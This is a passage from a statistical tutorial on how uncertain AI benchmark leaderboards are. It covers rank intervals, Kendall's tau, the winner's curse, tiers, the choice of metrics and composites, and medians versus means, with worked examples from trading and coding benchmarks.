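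The task may also have given better models little chance to do better. In a variant where the models had to trade, their choices ranked about the same as random picks. The models differed much more in consistency. When the researchers repeated the same situations, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in about 90% to 95%, with no measurable effect on regret. Because the replay used frozen situations, it also doesn't show how much money any of the models would have made.

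The same group had retracted three of its earlier findings, and its testing rules include two precautions that suit any benchmark. The first is to fix in advance when to compute the p-value. One of the group's p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so the result would have depended on when the group stopped. The second is to enter the same system twice under different names. Two entries with identical instructions differed in profit by about $3,500, and the group now treats any smaller difference as noise.

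## Stating how uncertain the whole ranking is

Pairwise tests show which gaps exceed the noise, but most readers look at a model's rank. That rank depends on every model's score, so the standard error of one score doesn't show how far the rank could move. If a model scores 60%, nine others score between 59% and 61%, and the standard error is 2 points, the model could rank anywhere from first to tenth, but a plain list gives it a single rank.

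A rank interval gives the range of places a model could hold. An evaluator can calculate one by ranking the models many times on resampled questions, or by counting how many pairwise tests each model wins and loses.

### Ranking again on resampled questions

This method extends the paired bootstrap from two models to all of them.

1. Draw $Q$ questions with replacement, as before.
2. Average every model's scores on this same draw, and rank the models.
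3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. For each model, record the share of repetitions in which it came first, second and so on. If models tie, divide the tied places equally among them.
5. For a 95% interval, add up a model's shares from first place downwards. The interval starts at the place where the total reaches 2.5% and ends where it reaches 97.5%.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls the table of shares from step 4 a rank probability matrix. The table below shows one for four invented models. It assumes that the models' scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, and that the gap between any two scores has a standard error of 2 points.

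| Model | Score | First | Second | Third | Fourth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 70% | 16% | 82% | 2% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| C | 66% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 3 |
| D | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

The evaluator's choice of what to resample determines which uncertainty the interval covers. Resampling the questions shows how the ranks would vary on new questions of the same kind. To check whether the ranking would repeat on the same questions, the evaluator keeps every question and resamples only the runs for each one.

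Zhou and colleagues resampled their 99 programming problems and then the runs of each problem. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking of 16 models, 12 were too close to separate, and the 95% rank intervals covered two to four places for every model but one. The count of 12 varied slightly with the bootstrap seed, rising to 13 for 5 of 50 seeds.

The shares favour the leading model too much because the resamples are drawn from scores that already include its good luck. If two models are equally good, the one that happens to lead will come first in 75% of resamples on average, when the right figure is 50%.

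### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a method that counts significant differences. For each of $M$ models:

1. Test whether each of the other models is better, using the paired differences, and apply Holm's correction to these $M-1$ tests at the 2.5% level.
2. If $b$ models are significantly better, the best place the model could hold is $b+1$.
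3. Test in the same way whether each of the other models is worse.
4. If $w$ models are significantly worse, the worst place the model could hold is $M-w$.

In the example, C and D are significantly worse than A, and no model is significantly better, so A's interval is 1 to 2. B leads C by two standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.023. That would be significant in a single test, but Holm's correction requires 0.0125 or less for the second-smallest of three p-values. B's interval is therefore 1 to 3 and C's is 2 to 3, both one place wider than the bootstrap gave. D's interval is still fourth place only.

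Each of these intervals contains its own model's true place with at least 95% probability, which is called marginal coverage. With 15 models, at least one interval could still be wrong fairly often. Simultaneous coverage means that all the intervals are right at once with 95% probability. To get it, the evaluator corrects for all the pairs together, which makes the intervals wider.

The two methods differ most when models are truly equal. If five models tie for the top, Neuhof and Benjamini define the true place of each as the whole range from 1 to 5, and an interval is correct only if it contains all of that range. In their simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals were correct only 66% of the time on average, while intervals from pairwise tests were correct 98% of the time. The luckiest of five equal models rarely comes fifth in the bootstrap resamples, so its interval can leave out fifth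 place. Without ties, both methods' intervals contained the true place at least 98% of the time. The pairwise intervals are often wider than they need to be.

The method also works for rankings based on votes. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to 45 chatbots from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, but the model in second place could have been anywhere from second to seventh. About half of the intervals matched the ones Arena publishes, and the rest were wider.

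The Holm-corrected tests of AlphaForgeBench in the previous section covered all 15 pairs at once, so counting their results gives simultaneous intervals.

| Model | Published place | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 |
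| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 to 6 |

Only first place is settled, though paired tests would probably narrow the other five intervals.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings of the same models agree. A pair of models is concordant if both orderings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they don't. With $n_c$ concordant pairs, $n_d$ discordant pairs and $n_0=M(M-1)/2$ pairs in total,

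$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_0}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orderings, -1 for reversed ones, and 0 when the orderings agree on half the pairs. Without ties, the share of discordant pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$.

AlphaForgeBench's two sets of questions provide an example with six models, ordered by Sharpe ratio.

| Model | Place on real-world questions | Place on constructed questions, temperature zero |
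|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 4 |

Six models make 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 passes Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, and no other pair changes order, so 13 pairs are concordant and two are discordant. Tau is $(13-2)/15=0.73$. At a temperature of 0.7, only one pair changes order, and tau is $13/15=0.87$. With so few models, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 give a tau of at least 0.73, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 3% of the time.

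Tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, so the basic formula can't reach 1 if there are any ties. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way of scoring models, gives the usual adjustment, tau-b:

$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{u_1u_2}}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the numbers of untied pairs in the first and second orderings. Suppose the evaluator treats GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 as tied on the real-world questions. Then 13 pairs are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied, so tau-b is $12/\sqrt{14\times15}=0.83$, compared with 0.80 from the basic formula. Tau-b can reach 1 when two orderings have exactly the same ties, but not when only one of them has ties.

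### A high tau with an unsettled top

Tau gives every pair the same weight, so a benchmark can get a high value by including weak models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose three of ten models are equally good and the other seven are much weaker and well separated from each other. On a new set of questions, each of the three pairs at the top will reverse half the time, for an average of 1.5 discordant pairs out of 45. The average tau is 0.93, although each of the top three has a one-in-three chance of coming first. Adding ten more weak, well-separated models raises the average tau to 0.98 and leaves the order of the top three just as uncertain.

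Counting significant pairs can also hide uncertainty about the order of neighbouring systems. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark in which systems continue a story in words, pictures and sound, compared 32 systems on 900 story transitions. The 95% interval for the difference in score excluded zero for 476 of the 496 pairs (96%), but for only 17 of the 31 pairs that were adjacent in the ranking. The top two systems scored 7.749 and 7.730.

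An evaluator can report the probability of being first alongside tau. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVidBench*, did so for a video benchmark with 100 questions. Kendall's tau-b across resamples was 0.83, which they take as a sign that the ranking is largely preserved. The leading model came first in 71% of resamples, and the next two had 95% rank intervals of 1 to 5 and 1 to 6. (The paper's text and table disagree on the number of models and some of the percentages. These figures, apart from tau-b, are from the table.)

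Top-three overlap is the number of models that appear in the top three of both rankings, divided by three. In the AlphaForgeBench example it is 3/3, even though tau is only 0.73, because all the changes are in the lower half. It is also 3/3 in the example with ten models, where chance decides which model comes first. The overlap may be enough for choosing a shortlist, but choosing the best model also requires the probability of being first.

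Some leaderboards now publish the uncertainty of their rankings. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a contest to detect errors made by models that describe images, gives each entry's rank interval and its probability of outranking the next entry. For the top systems in English, that probability was between 32% and 45%, so the higher-placed system outranked the next one in fewer than half of the resamples.

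First place can also be the most secure part of a ranking. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) re-ranked models on random halves of an 899-question test. The average tau for the top ten was 0.89, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed first in 94% of the samples. When each sample contained 90% of the questions, the figures rose to 0.97 and 100%, but these are weak evidence. If no question appears twice in a sample, a 90% sample is so similar to the full test that the gaps between models vary only a third as much as they would on a new full-size test. With random halves, the gaps vary about as much as they would on a new test, so the 94% figure is more informative.

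*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, compares how large a test must be to settle first place and to settle the whole order. In its mathematical bounds, the required size is inversely proportional to the square of a gap between models. For first place, that is the gap between the top two models, and for the whole order it is the smallest gap between any two models. If the leader is ahead by twice the smallest gap, settling first place takes about a quarter as many questions as settling the whole order.

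### New questions or new subjects

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much rank intervals depend on what the evaluator treats as a random draw. It uses existing MMLU answers from 15 models, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 scores per model.

Treating every score as independent gave each model a rank interval containing a single place. This overstates the precision, because the test counts 100 wordings of one question as 100 pieces of evidence. Averaging the scores within each subject and treating the 57 subjects as the sample made the intervals overlap, and three models could each have been fourth. Treating the prompt wordings as the sample gave narrow intervals again, even with only 57 wordings. The wider intervals therefore came from how much the models' relative strengths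 vary between subjects, not from having fewer subjects than wordings.

Many of the differences were also too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted a model as better only if it led by more than 2 points, the intervals overlapped however they defined the sample. In 27 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Dropping these subjects makes the remaining differences easier to see, but the new ranking covers only subjects where models differ. That makes it less useful to someone who wants a model for virology.

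A rank interval for the average over subjects doesn't tell a user how a model will rank in one new subject. For that, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* adds a second level:

1. Calculate a rank interval for each model in each subject.
2. For one model, sort the best places from these intervals, and separately the worst places.
3. Take a low value from the first list and a high value from the second as the ends of a prediction interval.

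With 47 MMLU subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini formed an interval from the 12th-best value in the first list and the 12th-worst in the second. If new subjects come from the same source as the old ones, this interval has at least a 45% probability of containing a model's true place in a new subject. The guarantee is low because they chose to keep roughly the middle half of the subjects. Every model's interval met it on ten subjects they had held back.

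Adding more questions per subject narrows each subject's rank interval, but the prediction interval stays wide if a model's true rank differs greatly between subjects, for example if it is second in law and ninth in algebra.

The same method could use assets in place of subjects, but there are only seven assets. Even a range from a model's best place to its worst across all seven assets' 95% intervals would guarantee only 70% coverage on a new asset. That guarantee would also hold only if the seven were a random sample of assets, which they are not, since five are large technology companies and two are cryptocurrencies.

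### The winner's curse

The top model on a leaderboard tends to score above its true ability, because scores also depend on luck and the model that comes first is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 questions. Across 3,000 simulated benchmarks, the winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true rate averaged only 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. Neither model's own score is too high on average, so the 1.2-point bias comes entirely from selecting the winner.

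The bias grows with the number of similar models. The table gives the expected excess of the top score when every model has a true score of 60% and is tested on 500 questions, calculated from the expected maximum of normally distributed errors. Correlation between the models' errors reduces the excess because shared errors raise or lower all the scores together without changing which model ranks first.

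| Equally good models | Excess with unrelated errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |

If one model is far ahead, luck hardly affects who wins, and the bias almost disappears. In the simulation, the bias fell to less than 0.01 points when the true gap was 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on AlphaForgeBench is about four standard errors, so its Sharpe ratio probably has very little of this bias.

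To estimate the bias on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues draw $m$ of the $Q$ questions with replacement, find the winner of the draw, and subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score in the draw. They average this excess over thousands of draws and multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/Q}$, because smaller draws are noisier. They use $m=Q^{0.9}$, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 questions. Smaller draws make the noise larger than the accidental gaps between nearly equal models, so the method is less likely to treat those gaps as real. In the earlier case of two equally good models, using smaller draws reduces the leader's average share of first places from 75% to about 70%, which is still too high.

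The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half the questions and scoring it again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction can also be too large. In the simulation with a true gap of 10 points, it subtracted 0.18 points from a score that had almost no bias.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, had 173 entries in February 2026, each combining a model with a program that lets it use tools. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A new record that beats the last by half a point is therefore weak evidence of progress. The seven earlier records aren't necessarily false, because the estimate is for the 2026 leaders and the bias in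 earlier records may have been different.

### Tiers and single places

The two leaders of SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. The entries tied for ninth had intervals from 5th to 21st place, even though these covered only the middle 80% of the resampled places. With so much overlap, publishing tiers may be clearer. Tiers are groups of models whose order can't be determined from the data.

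Xu and colleagues form tiers by going down the ranking from the top. The first model starts a tier. Each model after it joins the current tier if some place lies in its interval and in those of all the models already in the tier, and otherwise starts a new one. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 entries in the leading tier, because all 13 could be sixth. Of the 14 benchmarks, 12 had more than one model in the leading tier. The largest leading tier had 19 of 81 models, on a LiveBench test of following instructions that has only 50 questions.

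The main objection to tiers is that they depend on a level the evaluator chooses, which is the share of resampled places each interval keeps. The table shows how the tiers on SWE-bench Verified change with this level.

| Share kept | Entries in the leading tier | Number of tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 15 |
| 90% | 15 | 13 |
| 95% | 24 | 11 |
| 99% | 29 | 8 |

Every row uses the same data, yet an entry in 20th place could be advertised as top-tier at 95% but not at 90%. The evaluator should therefore fix the level before seeing the results. Publishing the whole rank probability matrix also helps, because readers can then apply any level.

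The size of the leading tier also depends on the resampling method. When Xu and colleagues treated problems from the same code repository as related, the tier shrank from 13 entries to four. But the problems come from only 12 repositories, and this version didn't use the smaller draws, which alone narrows the intervals. The smaller tier is therefore not clearly a better answer.

Tiers can also mislead, either by grouping models that differ significantly or by separating models whose rank intervals overlap. In the example with four models, the intervals from pairwise tests put A, B and C in one tier because all three could be second, although A is three standard errors ahead of C. The bootstrap intervals put only A and B together. On AlphaForgeBench, the five models behind Gemini 3 Pro form a single tier because all of them could be fourth, yet three pairs within it differ significantly. The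 unpaired tests don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' division of those five into two groups, but calling all five equal would also be wrong. Conversely, if three models had intervals of 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 8, the second and third would fall in different tiers even though their intervals overlap.

A more practical objection to tiers is that a user still has to pick one model. If only the score matters, the model with the highest score is the natural choice. It may well not be the best, but the models most likely to be better have nearly the same score, so the expected loss is small. Tiers are more useful when models also differ in price or speed, because the user can consider cheaper or faster models in the same tier. Even then, the user should look at the gap to the leader and its confidence interval. For example, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified includes entries 2.4 points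 behind the leaders, and the top three of its 13 members account for 86% of the first places.

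## Ranking again with other metrics and with medians

The rank intervals and tiers for AlphaForgeBench came from the Sharpe ratio. Scoring the same answers with another metric can change the order, either because the models are so close that chance decides their order under either metric, or because the metrics reward conflicting things, such as high returns and low risk. Re-ranking can show which reason applies, and it needs no new runs if the evaluator has kept the results of each answer.

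### The procedure

1. Before seeing any results, list the metrics and choose the one that will decide the main ranking.
2. Group the metrics that measure nearly the same thing, and pick one from each group.
3. Rank the models under each of these metrics and calculate Kendall's tau between the rankings.
4. For every pair of models that changes order, test the gap on both metrics. The reversal exceeds the noise only if one model leads significantly on the first metric and the other leads significantly on the second.
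5. Publish all the rankings, including those that disagree with the main one.

For step 4, the evaluator can use the paired bootstrap and calculate every metric on the same draw of questions.

Step 1 matters because the choice of metric can change which model ranks first. On AlphaForgeBench's constructed questions at temperature zero, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest annual return, Sharpe ratio and Sortino ratio, GPT-5.2 has the lowest drawdown and volatility, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest Calmar ratio.

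### Metrics that measure nearly the same thing

The next table ranks the six models on the 633 real-world questions under each metric. The places and tau values follow from the paper's published averages but do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Annual return, Sharpe and Sortino | Calmar | Drawdown | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 3 | 3= | 4 |
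| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 3= | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tau with the Sharpe ranking | 1 | -0.47 | -0.69 | -0.73 |

The value for drawdown is tau-b because two models tie. Between the Sharpe and Calmar rankings, 4 of the 15 pairs of models keep their order and 11 reverse, so tau is $(4-11)/15=-0.47$.

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the rankings by Sharpe ratio, annual return and Sortino ratio, find them identical, and conclude that the ranking is "robust to the choice of evaluation criterion". But these three metrics were unlikely to produce different rankings. The Sharpe and Sortino ratios have the same numerator and differ only in how they measure risk. If daily returns were symmetric around the risk-free rate, half of the squared deviations would lie below it, and the Sortino ratio would be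 $\sqrt{2}$ times the Sharpe ratio. In the published averages, it is between 1.67 and 1.71 times the Sharpe ratio for every model. Any luck that raises a model's Sharpe ratio therefore raises its Sortino ratio by about the same proportion, so the Sortino ranking adds almost no evidence to the Sharpe ranking.

Metrics from different groups are the real test of robustness, and the ranking fails it, since it largely reverses on drawdown and volatility.

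An evaluator should check which metrics belong together on data from a pilot or from earlier models, because names and formulas are not always a good guide. The Calmar ratio divides return by risk, as the Sharpe ratio does, but its ranking is much closer to the one by drawdown (tau-b of 0.83). *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two metrics that sound alike but were almost unrelated. Nine models wrote programs that scored 3,042 Chinese stocks each day, and a simulated portfolio bought the 75 stocks with the highest scores. One metric was the correlation between the ranking of the stocks and their returns over the next period. Across 38 runs, it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the other metric, the portfolio's return. The first metric covers all the stocks, whereas the portfolio holds only those at the top, and for most of the models the highest-scored tenth earned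 less than the second or third tenth.

Redundant metrics also weaken the common check of dropping one metric at a time from an overall score. If a score includes annual return, the Sharpe ratio and the Sortino ratio, dropping the Sharpe ratio would leave two metrics that rank the models identically. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks that require software tools, ran this check with nine metrics and 13 models. The lowest tau was 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs changed order each time. Changing the weight of a whole group of metrics is more informative. *FinTrace* did this too, giving half of the total weight to metrics from fixed rules and half to metrics from a language-model judge. Only one pair in the middle of the table swapped.

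In *HistGramBench*, Tran, He and colleagues (2026) also found that the ranking barely changed. They asked six models to redraw old mathematical diagrams as code and measured the share of facts, such as which lines are parallel, that each drawing preserved. Under ten variants of the scoring and weighting, only one pair of models changed order, a pair already called a tie in the main analysis. However, depending on the model, 58% to 85% of the lost score came from answers that produced no drawing, so scoring the finished drawings differently could affect only the rest.

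### Noise or a trade-off

The test in step 4 separates the two reasons for a reversal. The next table applies it to four of AlphaForgeBench's reversals, using the same rough unpaired method as before.

| Leader on the Sharpe ratio | Leader on the other metric | First lead, in standard errors | Second lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2, on drawdown | 8.0 | 8.9 |
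| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5, on volatility | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2, on Calmar | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek V3.2, on Calmar | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on drawdown reflects a real trade-off. Gemini 3 Pro's strategies have higher Sharpe ratios but deeper drawdowns, and both differences are so much larger than the noise that more questions of the same kind would almost certainly confirm them. Which model is better therefore depends on the investor. The reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on volatility is probably noise, because the two models are too close to rank on either metric.

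Twelve pairs of models swap order between the Sharpe ratio and drawdown. In seven of these pairs, each model has a significant lead on the metric where it ranks higher, even when Holm's correction covers all 30 tests on the two metrics. Five of the seven pairs involve Gemini 3 Pro. The other two are DeepSeek V3.2 against Gemini 3 Flash and against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Calmar reversals are much less certain. DeepSeek V3.2's lead over Grok 4.1 Fast is the clearest of the 15 Calmar gaps, but its p-value is 0.08 after Holm's correction, so no two models differ significantly on this metric. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, two of the 11 reversals would be significant in a paired test: DeepSeek V3.2's with Gemini 3 Pro and with Grok 4.1 Fast. The tau of -0.47 therefore compares a partly established ranking with a Calmar ranking that is mostly uncertain.

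The constructed questions support this reading. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.2 falls from first place on the Calmar ratio to a tie for last, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from fourth to first. The Calmar rankings on the two sets of questions have a tau-b of -0.41, while the Sharpe rankings have a tau of 0.73. But Gemini 3 Pro has the highest Sharpe ratio and the highest volatility on both sets, so the trade-off between return and risk recurs.

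The Calmar ratio is unstable partly because it can become very large when the drawdown is small. A strategy that earns 1% a year and never falls more than 0.2% has a ratio of 5, while one that earns 20% with a 20% drawdown has a ratio of 1. Averaging these ratios gives a lot of weight to strategies that hardly trade. Dividing each model's average return by its average drawdown avoids this, and all six models then score between 0.95 and 1.03. Gemini 3 Flash comes first instead of third, but its lead is so small that rounding in the published figures could change which model is first. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether to average before or after dividing.

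### Composite scores

Many benchmarks combine several metrics into one composite score, which gives a single ranking but requires weights. When no model is best on every metric, the top-ranked model can depend on the weights chosen.

Suppose an evaluator ranks the models in the AlphaForgeBench table by their average place across six metrics, splitting the weight between the three return-based metrics and the other three, Calmar, drawdown and volatility. With equal weights, Gemini 3 Flash comes first with an average place of 2.75, although it isn't first on any single metric. Gemini 3 Pro comes first if the return-based metrics get more than 68% of the weight, and DeepSeek V3.2 does if they get less than 38%.

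In *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), models traded 20 large American stocks over four months of 2025. Final return, drawdown and the Sortino ratio each have a different winner. The composite score gives the three metrics equal weight. Because their units differ, each is first converted to a z-score, a model's distance from the average of all entries divided by the entries' standard deviation.

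| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sortino ratio | Composite place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 0.0420 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.4% | 11.2% | 0.0299 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | 14.9% | 0.0309 | 4 |

Kimi-K2 is behind Qwen3-235B-Instruct on both return and drawdown, and ranks first because of its Sortino ratio. If the Sortino ratio had less than about 30% of the weight instead of a third, Qwen3-235B-Instruct would come first. A lower weight is arguably justified, because the Sortino ratio already includes return, so an equal-weight composite counts return twice.

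Another weakness of z-scores is that adding a model can change which of the others has the best composite score. Suppose a new model lost 10%, with a drawdown of 15% and a Sortino ratio of -0.05. Its results would greatly increase the standard deviations of return and the Sortino ratio but hardly affect that of drawdown. Kimi-K2's large lead on the Sortino ratio would then count for less, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct would move into first place, although neither model's results had changed. Using reference values fixed in advance for each metric would prevent this.

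The half-point gap in return between Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct is also small compared with the noise. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and Kimi-K2's return had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, apparently across those runs.

Quant-Arena has models develop a strategy on prices from 2022 and 2023, then tests it on 2024. The first period counts for 30% of the total score and the second for 70%. Within the first period, the strategy's return relative to the market makes up 60% of the quality score, and its Sharpe ratio makes up 20%. Qian and colleagues don't publish the formula for 2024, presumably to make the score harder to game, so readers can't find out how much its weights matter.

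Readers can still vary the weights of the two periods. The table includes all 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Weight of the first period | Winner | Its return in 2024 | Its Sharpe ratio in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 18.4% | 0.65 |
| 17% to 37% | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 10.7% | 0.86 |
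| 37% to 72% | GPT-6 Sol, extra-high effort | 8.6% | 1.89 |
| Above 72% | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 2.3% | 0.22 |

At the official weight of 30%, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by 51.29 to 51.14. Each entry seems to be a single run, so a second run might change the order. The low Sharpe ratio in the last row also shows why the choice of weight needs a reason. An evaluator who wants to know how strategies perform on unseen prices has little reason to give most of the weight to the prices the models used to develop them.

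The main argument for composites is that they can be less noisy than their parts, because the errors of different metrics partly cancel. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, ranked 15 models on summaries under three versions of the prompt. The average tau between versions was 0.683 for a composite of three metrics, higher than for any of the three alone. This result comes from one dataset and shows only that the composite's ranking changes less between prompts, not that the three metrics should have equal weight. A composite works best when its metrics are imperfect measures of one quality. When they measure qualities that conflict, publishing them separately is more useful because readers can apply their own weights.

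### What the mean and the median answer

The ranking can also change with how an evaluator summarises many results for one metric. Suppose model A's strategies return 4%, 4%, 4%, 4% and -30% in five runs, and model B's return 3% every time. A ranks first by median return (the middle value when the returns are in order), with 4% to B's 3%, but second by mean return, with -2.8% to B's 3%.

Someone who will run a strategy once and wants to know which model usually does better can use the median, since A wins in four runs out of five. Someone who will spread money over many runs should use the mean, because the total profit depends on both the usual gain and the rare large loss. If the five returns came from consecutive years, an investor using A would have lost 18% overall, while one using B would have gained 16%. For investment returns, the mean is usually the safer choice, and an evaluator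 who prefers the median should also report the worst losses.

The median is a better choice when extreme values come from measurement errors, such as a wrong price in the data. It also helps when a ratio becomes huge for reasons that have little to do with quality, as the Calmar ratio does. On the constructed questions, Gemini 3 Flash's average Calmar ratio for Microsoft shares was 1.147 at temperature zero, behind Gemini 3 Pro. At a temperature of 0.7 it was 1.323, the highest of the six models. Its Sharpe ratio hardly changed, but the standard deviation of its Calmar ratios rose from 0.92 to 2.71. This was probably due to a handful of strategies with tiny drawdowns, which would barely affect a median.

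Ratios are sometimes better summarized by a third kind of average, the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ values. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which measures how much faster models can make low-level programs, mainly reports this average. If one program becomes four times as fast and another becomes four times as slow, the ordinary mean of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which suggests a large improvement, while the geometric mean is 1, which indicates no overall change.

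### Problems with medians

When scores are close to normally distributed, the median is noisier than the mean. With $n$ independent scores, its variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{median})\approx\frac{1}{4n f(m)^2}$$

where $f(m)$ is the density of the scores at the true median $m$, or how tightly they cluster there. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the density at the centre is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the variance is $\pi\sigma^2/2n$. This is 57% more than the variance of the mean, $\sigma^2/n$. An evaluator who switches to medians would need 57% more questions to get the same precision. If extreme scores are common, the comparison can go the other way, because they increase the variance of the mean much more than that of the median.

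The median is useless for right-or-wrong questions. A model that solves 51% of the questions has a median score of 1, as does a model that solves 99%, while a model that solves 49% has a median of 0. Medians are useful on such a benchmark only after the evaluator averages the scores within larger units, such as subjects.

Medians also complicate paired comparisons. The median of the differences between two models' scores can differ from the difference between their median scores, whereas with means the two are always equal.

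| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| A minus B | -1 | -1 | 6 | -1 | 1.33 |

A's median is two points higher than B's, but the median per-question difference (A minus B) is -1, because B does better on two of the three questions. The evaluator has to choose whether to compare the models' typical scores or the typical difference between their scores on the same question.

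Comparing models by the median of their per-question differences may not produce a ranking, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three questions, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2. By the median difference, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Ranking each model by its own median avoids such cycles, and the paired bootstrap gives the standard error of the gap between two medians.

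Ranking by the median over several datasets also changes what a company gains by tuning its model for the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that an improvement on any dataset helps under the mean, but under the median it helps only if it lifts a score from below the best rival's median to at least that level. The paper calculates how many scores a company must lift in this way to reach first place. For example, suppose a model scores 60, 65, 68, 80 and 90 on five datasets and the best rival's median is 70. Raising the 68 to 70 would be enough to draw level, but raising the 90 to 100 would leave the model's median at 68.

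### Trimmed and interquartile means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The evaluator sorts the scores, discards the same share from each end and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is a trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest quarters. For normally distributed scores, its variance is about 20% higher than that of the ordinary mean, compared with 57% for the median.

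*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for programs that learn by trial and error, which researchers often train only a few times because training is expensive. The method pools the runs from all tasks, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. In the paper's tests, the interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and could detect an improvement with far fewer runs. The median across tasks depends on the size of at most two scores, whereas the interquartile mean uses half of them.

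Its disadvantage is that the discarded quarter may contain the failures that matter most. In the example with five returns, A's interquartile mean is 4%, which, like the median, doesn't reflect the 30% loss. In *SUN* (2026), which tests methods of teaching programs to explore mazes, the leading method ranked first by the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. Another version of the method ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because it collapsed with some seeds in the two hardest mazes and the trimming removed those seeds.

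The median was more sensitive to failures here because researchers in this field usually average the seeds for each task before taking the median over tasks. A collapsed seed therefore lowers its task's average before the median is taken. An evaluator should state whether a summary is taken over runs, questions or tasks, and in what order the results were averaged.

### Market-Bench: the average and the best run

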